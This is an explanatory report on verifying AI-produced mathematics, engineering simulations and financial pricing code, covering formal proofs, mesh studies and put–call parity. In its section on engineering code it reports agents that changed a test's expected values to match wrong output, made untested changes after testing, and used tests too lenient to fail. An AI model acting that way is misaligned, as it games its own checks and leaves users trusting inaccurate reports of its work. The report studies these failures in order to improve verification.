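The product of 10 and −1 is −10, which has no real square root. Lean's square-root function must return something for every real number, so it returns 0, and the inequality holds because 0 is less than 4.5. Lean also treats any number divided by 0 as 0. In whole-number arithmetic, it sets 2 − 3 to 0 and rounds 1/7 down to 0. In an AI session that Mickus and Petkevičius studied, the model wrote 12 to the power 1/7, and Lean evaluated it as 12⁰, or 1, instead of about 1.43.

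The table also shows why some mistakes are harder to notice than others. A formal statement that claims more than the original is often false, so failing to find a proof is a warning. One that claims less can have a valid proof, so the user gets no such warning. Anyone comparing the two statements should therefore look especially for extra conditions and weaker conclusions.

In an extreme case, a theorem's conditions contradict each other. A theorem about numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 1 is true because no such numbers exist, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built programs to detect such contradictions, as well as counterexamples and risky arithmetic, and ran them on about 10,000 statements from five collections of test problems and their variants. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked proof of the defect.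 The same problem can appear in several variants, so these figures don't give an error rate. The programs also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, one test problem included finding when an inequality becomes an equality, but its Lean version omitted that part.

Counts of proved results can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius examined ten goals in a project on faster multiplication. The project's website marked five as "Proved", but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered fixed special cases. In one session, an AI proved 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none of them made progress toward the open goal.

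### What experts and AI systems miss in statements

Careful experts also make these mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, a set of Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. The team, which included Buzzard, wrote the statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited every statement.

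The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations. For another 7 papers, they showed that the published theorem was false because it was missing an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound that is a multiple of a logarithm. In the smallest case the logarithm is 0, so the bound is 0, but the quantity it should bound is positive. People reviewed the AI findings and fixed the problems before releasing the statements, and nobody has reported another misformalisation since.

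At least 22% of the formalisations still contained a mistake after expert review. The rate could be higher for harder mathematics, because 36 of the 50 statements came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. The audits may have worked so well partly because the models were instructed to test special cases and look for a quick proof or disproof, which is a stronger check than rereading.

Such errors also appear common in a larger collection, FormalConjectures, which contains formal statements of open problems and some solved ones. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 it had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

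*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes another project, in which about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Opus 4.5 produced 30,000 lines of Lean about the theory of machine learning. The AI missed three false statements in several rounds of checking, and a person later found them. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve. That can work if the curve only rises or only falls, but this curve did both.

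The three statements were false, so the AI could not prove them. It kept leaving gaps marked "sorry" and suggesting more and more drastic rewrites of the proof. A person finally found counterexamples to the statements. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every statement before the AI tries to prove it, and check the statement again if the AI keeps failing.

The two projects' results are compatible. In AI4SLT, an older model judged statements it was already working on. In AnnalsChallenge, newer models instructed to look for counterexamples examined statements that people had written. Together, the results support having both a person and a fresh AI session check an important statement.

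An AI's approval alone is weak evidence. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the theorems that Gemini 3.8 Flash classed as fully formalised were not, because the formal statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes, but it recognised only 52.4% of the theorems that were fully formalised. A team using GPT-6 Sol as a filter would rarely approve a bad statement, but people would have to check nearly half of the good ones.

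### When the prose and the formal proof differ

A correct Lean proof does not show that the prose argument beside it is correct. Suppose someone writes that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, so 7 is prime. An AI asked to formalise this could instead have Lean divide 7 by each smaller number. Lean would accept the proof because 7 is prime. But the prose argument is wrong, and anyone who reused it would conclude that 9 is prime.

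Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call translating a proof into Lean. The first is to start from a correct formal statement and find any proof that Lean accepts, which shows that the theorem is true. The second is to translate every definition and step of the prose faithfully. This is much harder, but only it would show that the written argument is sound.

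Mickus and Petkevičius argue that a formal proof may not match its prose version, and give as an example OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They say the Lean version changes what the paper assumes about derivatives. This doesn't make the formal proof invalid, but someone who wants to use the theorem should take its assumptions from the Lean statement rather than from the paper.

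Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers. For a particular paper, the useful check is still to compare the translation with the original.

The Riemann hypothesis has the opposite problem, since its formal proof came without a prose version. Rubinstein has been using several AI systems to write a readable account. The 265-page second draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The theorem doesn't depend on them, because the Lean proof is complete, but mathematicians need the explanation to understand the argument or apply its ideas elsewhere.

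A team can also provide both a paper and a formal proof. Claude wrote both for an earlier Anthropic result, which raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper, confirmed the result and wrote a short version for experts.

### What people find in prose proofs

Without a formal proof, a mathematician has to check whether each step of the argument is justified. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, more than half of them without Lean code. Buzzard reports that by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is a small share of roughly 400, but it includes only errors noticed in the first few weeks.

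First impressions of a proof can be wrong even when experts are involved. In OpenAI's First Proof exercise, an earlier test of AI on research-level problems, one attempt initially seemed likely to be correct, but OpenAI reassessed it after criticism from experts and the wider community. A favourable first reading is therefore weaker evidence than public review by specialists who have had time to challenge the proof.

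In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) studied 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. Some of the assessments came from a review project in which they took part. They found no confirmed major error in any of the main results. OpenAI had released Lean proofs of all ten, with no unproved steps marked "sorry" in the main results, so much of the remaining work was checking whether the formal statements matched the papers and whether the prose made sense.

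The reviews varied in depth. Three of the ten results had only one assessment each. For a result in geometry, one reviewer asked for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that review as incomplete verification, which is different from finding an error. They also distinguish a missing step that a reader can easily supply from one that nobody has yet justified. Other reviewers could adopt these categories, since a reviewer may report "no errors found" after anything from a full reconstruction to a quick look.

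One apparent error turned out to be a mistake in the review. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer's objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the original. When a reviewer, human or AI, reports a wrong sign or index, someone should check the typeset page before rejecting the proof.

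Later research can also help check results. One mathematician proved a stronger version of an OpenAI result about the difficulty of certain computing problems, which implies the original result if the proof is valid. Another found a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI had also disproved. The counterexample confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's stronger claim that there is an infinite family of counterexamples. The second mathematician worked separately from OpenAI's project but had help from its model GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check wasn't fully independent.

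### Computed answers

Some answers are easy to check by substituting them back into the problem, but a claim that a list of answers is complete needs a separate check. Suppose an AI says the solutions of x² = 2ˣ are 2 and 4. Substitution confirms both, since 2² = 2² and 4² = 2⁴, but the list omits a third solution, about −0.767. At x = −1 the left side is larger (1 against ½), and at x = 0 the right side is larger (1 against 0), so the two sides must be equal somewhere in between.

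Close numerical agreement isn't proof either. For example, e raised to the power π√163 agrees with a whole number to 12 decimal places but is not a whole number. Mickus and Petkevičius record calculations to 60 digits as supporting evidence but don't count them as proof. Such a calculation may be enough for an engineer who needs a value to four digits, but it isn't enough for a mathematician who wants to claim that two formulas are exactly equal.

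When no quick test exists, reviewers usually compare the result with an expert's solution. That solution can also be wrong, as some of the physicists' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* were.

Suppose researchers compare an AI's answers with human solutions to 50 problems. The human solutions are wrong on three problems, and the AI is wrong on a different one. If the researchers assume the human solutions are always right, they will count all four disagreements as AI errors and give the AI a score of 92% when it deserves 98%. They should examine both solutions whenever the answers differ, preferably by having someone who hasn't seen either one redo the step where the solutions diverge.

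Comparing AI solutions with human ones can also save time. If a team already has human solutions to 50 problems like those in *TheoPhysEval*, it can get AI solutions to all of them for under $150 and have an expert examine only the problems on which the answers differ, plus a few on which they agree. The comparison alone would miss any problem on which the human and the AI made the same mistake.

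A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is right, as *From Proof to Program* demonstrated with competition problems. That may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but anyone who wants to use the method on another problem has to check the method too.

### A checklist for each form of result

The table gives rough estimates of how long it takes to check one result if the checker already knows the field and, for formal proofs, can read Lean.

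| Form of result | What to check | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a statement already in Mathlib | Compare the statement with the original. Use a tool to confirm that the code proves it. List the axioms. Run at least two independent, up-to-date checkers on an export. | Minutes of reading, plus the time to set up the checks |
| Formal proof with new definitions | Do all of the above. Read every definition the statement uses, test it on known examples and try to disprove the statement. Ask an AI to audit it in a fresh session. | About an hour for every 100 lines of definitions |
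| Prose proof with a formal proof | Check the formal proof as above, then compare its assumptions and conclusion with those in the paper. Read the prose argument if anyone will reuse it. | As above, plus an hour or more for the comparison |
| Prose proof alone | Have two specialists work through it separately. Test each intermediate claim on simple cases, look up the theorems it cites and record which steps nobody has checked. | Days to months |
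| Computed answer with a certificate | Check the certificate and confirm that it covers the whole claim, including any claim of completeness. | Minutes |
| Computed answer without a certificate | Try special cases, then solve the problem again by a different method. Examine both solutions if they disagree. | Minutes to a day for a well-defined calculation |

The person checking a formal proof should also record the versions of Lean, Mathlib and each external checker. If someone later finds a bug in one of them, the record shows which proofs to recheck. Rerunning a check takes computer time but almost no human time, if somebody has kept the exported proof.

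## Checking engineering calculations and simulation code

Lean can prove a theorem, but no program can prove that a bridge will stand, so engineers combine several partial checks. They were using most of these checks long before AI systems wrote simulation code.

Most engineering simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature or stress varies across space and time. A program can rarely solve them exactly, so it divides the object into a mesh of small pieces and calculates an approximate solution. The finite element method, the usual choice for structures, works this way.

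A simulation's result can be wrong because the program contains a mistake, the mesh is too coarse, the equations leave out something important, or someone described the wrong object. Engineers therefore test the program on a problem with a known solution, refine the mesh, compare the result with measurements and make an estimate by hand. Roy explains in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that engineers generally need to test the program only once for each set of options, but must estimate the numerical error again for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones.

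### Testing the program on a known solution

The simplest way to test a simulation program is to run it on a problem with a known exact solution. But few realistic problems have exact solutions, and the ones that do are often too simple to test the whole program. For example, when a fluid lies between two plates and one of them slides, the fluid's speed increases linearly from the stationary plate to the moving one. The internal friction term depends on the curvature of the speed profile, which is zero here, so a program that calculates the term wrongly could still give the right answer.

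A manufactured solution avoids this problem. The engineer chooses the answer first, then works out which problem it solves. Suppose an AI system has written a program for the temperature along a heated rod of length 1, whose ends stay at zero. In suitable units, the equation is

−u″(x) = s(x)

where u is the temperature at position x, u″ is its second derivative and s is the heat supplied there. The engineer picks u(x) = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives −π² sin(πx), so the heat supplied must be π² sin(πx). The engineer enters that heat source, runs the program and compares the output with sin(πx), which is exactly 1 at the middle of the rod. It doesn't matter that nobody would heat a real rod like this, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

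Checking the order of accuracy takes more than one run, because it describes how fast the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer. In a second-order method, halving the mesh spacing should divide the error by about 2², or 4. The table shows the temperature that a standard second-order method gives at the middle of the rod, with and without a coding mistake that makes the rod's conductivity 5% too high.

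| Pieces in the mesh | Correct program | Conductivity 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0530 | 1.0029 |
| 8 | 1.0130 | 0.9647 |
| 16 | 1.0032 | 0.9554 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four each time the mesh is refined. On the coarsest mesh, the faulty program looks more accurate than the correct one because its two errors nearly cancel. On finer meshes, its result settles near 0.952 instead of 1, which reveals the mistake.

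Roy ranks the ways of judging whether simulation code is correct. An expert's opinion that the output looks right is the least rigorous, and a test of whether the error shrinks at the expected rate is the most rigorous. A well-chosen automatic test is therefore better evidence that the code is correct than a person's inspection of the results.

The chosen solution should be smooth and make every term in the equations matter. A straight line would be a poor choice for the rod, because its second derivative is zero. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, shows that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Its blind tests also include mistakes the method can't expose. According to Roy, these generally include mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to crashing. Each option that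 changes the equations also needs a new manufactured problem, which used to take a lot of work.

AI systems can now do much of that work. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that writes the code for manufactured solutions, derives the matching source terms and runs the mesh studies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used manufactured solutions to audit a collection of solvers intended for training language models, and compared some of the solvers with published results.

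If an agent leaves a term out of the equation, it may leave out the same term when it derives the heat source, and its program will then pass the test. The equation used in the test should therefore come from the specification, and an ordinary algebra program can do the differentiation.

### Refining the mesh

In a real problem nobody knows the exact answer, so the engineer solves it on at least three meshes. Suppose a program calculates how far a beam bends, and the answers are 0.920, 0.980 and 0.995 millimetres as the spacing halves twice. The changes are 0.060 and 0.015, so the second is a quarter of the first. The formula for the observed order of accuracy is

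p = ln[(f₂ − f₃) / (f₁ − f₂)] / ln r

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the answers on the fine, medium and coarse meshes, and r is the ratio between the spacings. Here p = ln 4 / ln 2, which is 2. If further refinements keep dividing the change by 4, the remaining changes will add up to 0.015/(4 − 1), or 0.005. The extrapolated answer is therefore 1.000.

The estimated error on the finest mesh is about 0.5%. The true error is equally likely to be above or below this estimate, so engineers multiply it by a safety factor. Roy cites a recommended factor of 1.25 for three meshes that show the expected order, which gives about 0.6% here. With only two meshes, the engineer has to assume the order, and the recommended factor is 3.

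If the answers had been 0.920, 0.980 and 1.010, the second change would be half the first and the observed order would be 1, which is a warning sign in a second-order method. The program may contain a mistake, such as a less accurate formula at the boundary, or it may have stopped calculating too early. The mesh may also be too coarse or uneven, or the real solution may have a sudden jump. The engineer can run the same program on a smooth manufactured solution. If the order returns to 2, the cause is probably the mesh or the problem being solved, and if it stays at 1, the code needs correcting. Ignoring the warning also distorts the extrapolated answer, which is 1.020 with an assumed order of 2 but 1.040 with the observed order of 1.

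An order slightly below the expected one is common. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a NASA-hosted tutorial on flow simulation, reports an order of 1.79 instead of 2 for a supersonic engine inlet. It suggests causes such as uneven spacing, shock waves and the treatment of turbulence. Lockard, of NASA, cites a review that found some flow problems show the expected order only on meshes so fine that the error is already as small as 0.1%.

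An engineer can tell little about the error from a report that "the answer changed by only 5%" between two meshes. Roy calculates that the error after such a change would be about 0.7% for a third-order method when the spacing is halved, but 9.1% for a first-order method when the spacing is cut by a third. An engineer who gets such a report from an AI should ask for the method's order and both mesh spacings.

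A mesh study also can't replace the test on a known solution. The faulty rod program's answers change by 0.0382 and then by 0.0093, which gives the expected order of about 2. An engineer who didn't know that the right answer is 1 would accept 0.952.

### Comparing the result with measurements

Even an accurate solution is misleading if the equations don't describe the real object. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for verifying and validating simulations, including V&V 10 for solid structures and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer. V&V 20 compares the gap between the simulation and a measurement with their combined uncertainty:

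u = √(u²numerical + u²input + u²measurement)

Suppose the simulation predicts that the beam will bend by 1.000 mm, but it bends by 0.960 mm in a test. The uncertainty is 0.005 mm from the mesh, 0.015 mm from inputs such as the stiffness of the steel, and 0.012 mm from the measurement, which combine to about 0.020 mm. The gap of 0.040 mm is twice that, so the model itself probably has an error, perhaps because a support is stiffer than the model assumes. If the beam had bent by 0.990 mm, the gap of 0.010 mm would be smaller than the uncertainty, and the test could not reveal an error in the model even if there were one.

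A program can do this arithmetic, but an engineer still has to judge whether the test is close enough to the real use, since a beam that behaves as predicted under a light load may not under a heavy one. The measurement must also not have been used to tune the model. If an AI agent adjusted the stiffness until the simulation gave 0.960 mm, the match is no evidence that the model is right.

### The hand estimate and the loss of Sleipner A

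Many structures are too large or expensive to test before use, so a rough hand calculation is especially valuable. It shares no code or mesh with the simulation, and the engineer should do it before seeing the simulated answer.

Suppose a concrete wall spans 4 metres between its supports, 60 metres under water, with air behind it. Water pressure rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for each metre of depth, so it is about 600 here. A strip of wall 1 metre high carries 600 × 4 = 2,400 kilonewtons, and by symmetry each support takes half, or 1,200. This result doesn't depend on the mesh or on how the program models concrete, so a simulation that gives 640 kilonewtons per support has an error somewhere.

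The designers of the Sleipner A platform made an error of about that size. In August 1991 the platform's concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord while builders were preparing to attach the deck. The research organisation SINTEF traced the failure to an inaccurate finite element model of a tricell, a small triangular space where the base's large round cells meet. The model, made in the widely used program NASTRAN, underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, so the real stresses were almost twice as large. The total loss was about $700 million.

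Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that an erroneously low calculated load led the designers to leave out stirrups, the steel ties that resist shear, in the wall that failed. Either continuing the stirrups higher up the wall or making another set of steel bars about half a metre longer would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) identifies two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the steel.

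After the platform sank, the builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion, and tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed the causes, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The case involved no AI, but it shows that experienced engineers using established software can also accept a wrong result. The 1997 paper recommends more teaching of basic structural mechanics and closer coordination between the preliminary design and the detailed analysis. *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, revisits some of the original mistakes and notes that experienced engineers can often predict where the forces will be greatest.

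Rough estimates should also help with AI-written simulations, because the errors are often large. When Song and colleagues solved a sample of the AI-written MOOSE files, 56 of the 63 comparable files that described the wrong problem gave answers that differed from the reference solution by more than 1%. The median error was nearly twice the size of the correct solution. Of the 48 files that passed every check on the equations, only 6 were off by more than 1%. A hand estimate won't reveal a 2% error, but it should expose many errors as large as the median one.

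### Why AI agents submit wrong code after testing it

Hamdi and Shor's November 2026 study provides the most detailed evidence on how AI agents check engineering code. It used 17 finite element tasks, including permanent deformation of metal, bending of thin plates and vibration of three-dimensional structures. Each task came with a detailed specification. Fifteen models each tried every task five times, writing the code in a single pass without running it. An attempt succeeded if the code's output matched that of a reference program on all the researchers' test inputs.

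Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of attempts correct. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon reached 82.4%, and the weakest model reached 32.9%. Success rates also varied widely by task. Fourteen models solved one mesh-building task every time, but only 4 of 75 attempts succeeded on a task about the mathematical functions for a triangular plate element.

The model that wrote the best code did not write the best tests. In a separate part of the study, a model's test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected faulty versions the researchers had prepared. This resembles mutation testing, but with faults chosen for each task. On average, 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tests succeeded, compared with 49.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

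Six models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code, using two setups. With one of these, SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. These measures can differ even more on a single task. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, all ten possible sets of three attempts include a success, but only one consists entirely of successes, so the scores are 100% and 10%.

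The 96.5% is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right, and comparing the attempts would help with that. The two scores imply that Opus 5's three attempts are all right 77.1% of the time, all wrong 3.5% of the time, and mixed 19.4% of the time. If three attempts agree on a good range of inputs, they should be right about 96% of the time (77.1 out of 80.6), compared with 85.9% for a single attempt. Three attempts cost about $1.40 in total. Agreement is weaker evidence on a hard task, because these figures are averages across tasks. Opus 5 solved 13 tasks every time and the other four only one to three times out of five.

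Running the code didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna solved one vibration task in all five single-pass attempts, but in none of the five attempts with OpenHands, where it could run code.

The agents submitted 249 programs that were wrong, and they had run some kind of check on every one. The study sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six categories. A submission could fall into more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

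| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, which a wrong program can also have. |
| Test and program shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers. |
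| Agent changed the test to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna made an untested change that produced an impossible negative value. |
| Test was too lenient to fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

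More than half of the wrong submissions had both of the first two weaknesses. *FEM-Bench* (2025), which introduced the original version of this benchmark, lists symmetry and the balance of forces among the standard checks in mechanics. Like other consistency checks, these can reveal an error, but passing them doesn't show that the numbers are right. An engineer reading an agent's test report should therefore ask which shapes and loads it tried and where each expected answer came from. A program can prevent two of the other weaknesses by locking the tests and accepting only the exact version of the code that passed them.

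The percentages are approximate because three AI judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 submissions, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. The researchers also didn't examine the checks behind correct submissions. Those checks may have been just as narrow. If so, narrow tests let errors through but don't predict which programs are wrong.

### Separating the coder from the tester

Hamdi and Shor then split the work between two agents. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the specification. The tester could run the program but not see its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve the final submission.

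With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance that all three attempts succeeded was 88.8%, the highest in the study. That chance was 84.7% with the roles reversed, and in single-pass attempts it was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The first arrangement had a 97.6% chance of at least one success and solved 15 of the 17 tasks every time, at about 77 cents per attempt.

One record from the reversed pair shows how the tester helped. Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material and checked it against an exact solution for uniform stretching, which it matched almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left 4 failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The inside should have moved by that amount too, but it didn't, and this helped Fable find a wrong derivative.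 The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the researchers' own.

The result supports using a separate tester, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tester. Astra and Fable never worked alone with the ability to run code, so some of the gain may have come from running and revising the program. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing single agents with pairs that have the same computing budget.

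The study also covers only 17 tasks with five attempts each, and its two agent setups differ in their prompts, tools and rules, so it can't show which difference mattered. Hamdi and Shor provided complete specifications, so they did not test whether the agents could turn a description into the right equations, which is a large part of the job. Song and colleagues gave models ordinary descriptions of the physics, and only 14–27% of the files from the first three models they tested both ran and satisfied every check. Different software and settings account for some of the gap between the two studies' results.

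### Aviation's rule for tools that nobody checks

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that aviation developers must qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required process, unless someone independently verifies its output. Qualification means showing, for a particular aircraft system, that the tool doesn't introduce errors or hide them.

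For example, a compiler turns source code into a program the aircraft's computer can run. It usually needs no qualification because the developers test the finished program. A tool that generates source code from diagrams for the most critical software needs qualification if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams, and it has to meet 76 objectives. Most tools only check software and can't change it, and these have to meet 14.

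Under the rule, a company can use an unqualified AI to write flight software if the company verifies the code as thoroughly as it would verify code written by a person. But if an AI replaces a required human review, the company must qualify the AI or independently confirm its work, which may mean doing the review again. A person doesn't always have to do the verification, because the guidance also covers using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one.

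The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts those standards as one way to meet US rules. EASA, the European aviation regulator, takes the same approach to AI tools. It says that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, and that other AI tools used in safety-related work need qualification in proportion to the risk.

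Qualifying an AI reviewer is currently difficult. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points out that AI output is probabilistic, while the qualification process expects predictable tools. It also raises the question of whether anyone can estimate how many errors such a tool would miss. It concludes that a human must stay involved until the qualification standard changes. This reason for human involvement is based on current rules and could weaken as the rules and the evidence improve. In June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) listed an aviation standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983, as due at the end of the year. It also listed a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

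### What a licensed engineer must still do

Professional rules also require human supervision, which test results cannot replace. In the United States, a licensed engineer must be in "responsible charge" of engineering work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines this as direct control and personal supervision from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings afterwards, without involvement in the design, does not meet the definition, so an engineer who receives a finished AI design and signs it would not meet it either, even if every calculation were correct.

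The most specific guidance on AI is PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. It requires engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers and see how the output responds to changes in the inputs. They must independently verify AI-generated designs and calculations, using traditional methods or professional judgement. They must also record the tool's version and the checks they made, and tell clients when AI materially influenced the work. Engineers remain fully responsible and can't use the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

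The guideline calls for more human review because nobody can inspect the internal logic of most language models. That is reasonable for a written opinion, but less convincing for a calculation that has passed strong independent tests, where extra work on the specification and the choice of tests would probably achieve more than another reading.

The next table shows how much of each duty a machine could take over. The engineer stays responsible for all of them.

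| Duty | What a machine can do | What the engineer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on known answers | Run the tests and report failures | Choose cases that resemble the job |
| Estimate the numerical error | All of the calculation | Decide how much error is acceptable |
| See how changed inputs affect the result | Run the variations | Set realistic ranges |
| Check that the input describes the right problem | Compare the file with the specification | Confirm the specification against the drawings and site |
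| Compare the result with measurements | Calculate the gap and the uncertainty | Judge whether the test resembles the real use |
| Keep records | Log versions, inputs and test results | Record the reasons for design decisions |
| Direct the design and sign it | Nothing that replaces the engineer | Make or supervise the decisions, and accept responsibility |

American guidance is less settled. In October 2026, NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) described a working group still gathering views on how AI agents affect an engineer's obligations. Until the group reports, a firm that uses agents can reduce the risk by having the engineer approve the loads, design method and acceptance criteria before the agent starts, and any later changes to them. A dated record of those approvals would be better evidence of responsible charge than a signature on the finished calculation.

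## Checking pricing, risk and reporting code in finance

Many derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, rarely trade. A bank therefore can't test a derivative's calculated price as well as an engineer can test a beam calculation by loading the beam and measuring how far it bends. Most of the other checks resemble those for simulation code. The table lists them in a sensible order, starting with the contract's terms because the later checks assume those are correct.

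| Step | What it tests | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the contract terms and data | Whether the program values the right thing | A coding mistake |
| Compare with a closed formula, one that gives the exact answer directly | The arithmetic, on a simple case | A wrong input used on both sides |
| Test limits and no-arbitrage relations | Whether the prices fit together | An error that shifts all the prices consistently |
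| Reprice with a second model | The method and the code | A misreading that both models share |
| Reconcile totals | Whether any trade is missing or counted twice | A wrong price for every trade |
| Test on past data | Whether the model fits real markets | A small error, or a market that has since changed |
| Watch the program in use | Failures that appear later | A slow error that stays within the limits |

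A no-arbitrage relation is a rule that prices must satisfy, or else a trader could profit without risk. Testing pricing code against such a relation is the financial version of the relation-based tests for the variance function.

### An option with the wrong volatility

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at that price. Suppose an AI system writes a program to value a one-year call and put on a share that costs €100 and pays no dividend. The strike is also €100 and the interest rate is 5%. The share's volatility, which measures how much its price tends to move in a year, is 20%.

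If the holder can use the option only on its last day, the Black–Scholes formula gives the price of the call:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate, T the time in years and σ the volatility. N(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below d. In this example d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15, so the call is worth 100 × 0.6368 − 95.12 × 0.5596, or €10.45. The matching formula for the put gives €5.57.

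Suppose someone enters a volatility of 25%. The program returns €12.34 for the call and €7.46 for the put. Neither price looks strange, but a firm that bought at those prices would pay 18% too much for the call and 34% too much for the put.

The best-known no-arbitrage relation for options is put–call parity. Someone who buys the call and sells the put will pay €100 for the share in a year, whatever its price is then. If the price is higher, they use the call, and if it is lower, the owner of the put sells them the share. The pair must therefore be worth the share price minus today's value of €100, or 100 − 95.12 = €4.88. Volatility doesn't appear in the relation, so if someone enters the wrong volatility for both options, the wrong prices still differ by €4.88 and parity can't reveal the error.

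Checking limits doesn't help here either. The call must be worth at least €4.88 and no more than the share, and both €10.45 and €12.34 are in that range. If the tester sets the volatility close to zero, the call's price should approach €4.88, and it does, because the code is correct.

A second model finds more coding mistakes, but it also misses wrong inputs if it reads them from the same file. A binomial tree divides the year into steps, lets the share price move up or down at each one, and works backwards from the final values. It values the call at €10.43 with 100 steps and €10.45 with 1,000. This agreement with the first program is good evidence that neither contains a coding mistake. But if both programs read a wrong volatility of 25% from the same input file, they will agree just as closely on €12.34. Whoever runs the second model should take its inputs from their original sources.

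The next table shows four faults and the check that reveals each one.

| Fault | Call | Put | Call minus put | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.45 | 5.57 | 4.88 | |
| Volatility of 25% | 12.34 | 7.46 | 4.88 | Market prices, or the source of the volatility |
| Program doesn't discount the strike | 7.72 | 7.72 | 0 | Parity |
| Interest rate entered as 0.5% | 8.20 | 7.70 | 0.50 | Parity, if the tester looks up the rate separately |
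| Holder may use the option early | 10.45 | 5.57 | 4.88 | The contract |

In the last row, the program meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. If the holder can sell the share at any time during the year, the put is worth about €6.09. The right to use the call early adds no value when the share pays no dividend, so a tester who checked only the call would find no error.

If the options trade, the tester can easily check the volatility by finding the value that makes the formula match the market price. A call that trades at €10.45 implies a volatility of 20%. If a share has no traded options, someone has to choose a volatility based on past prices or similar companies. A program can calculate the candidates, but choosing one requires a judgement about the future, and the option price can't be more reliable than that judgement.

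### How little a year of past data can prove

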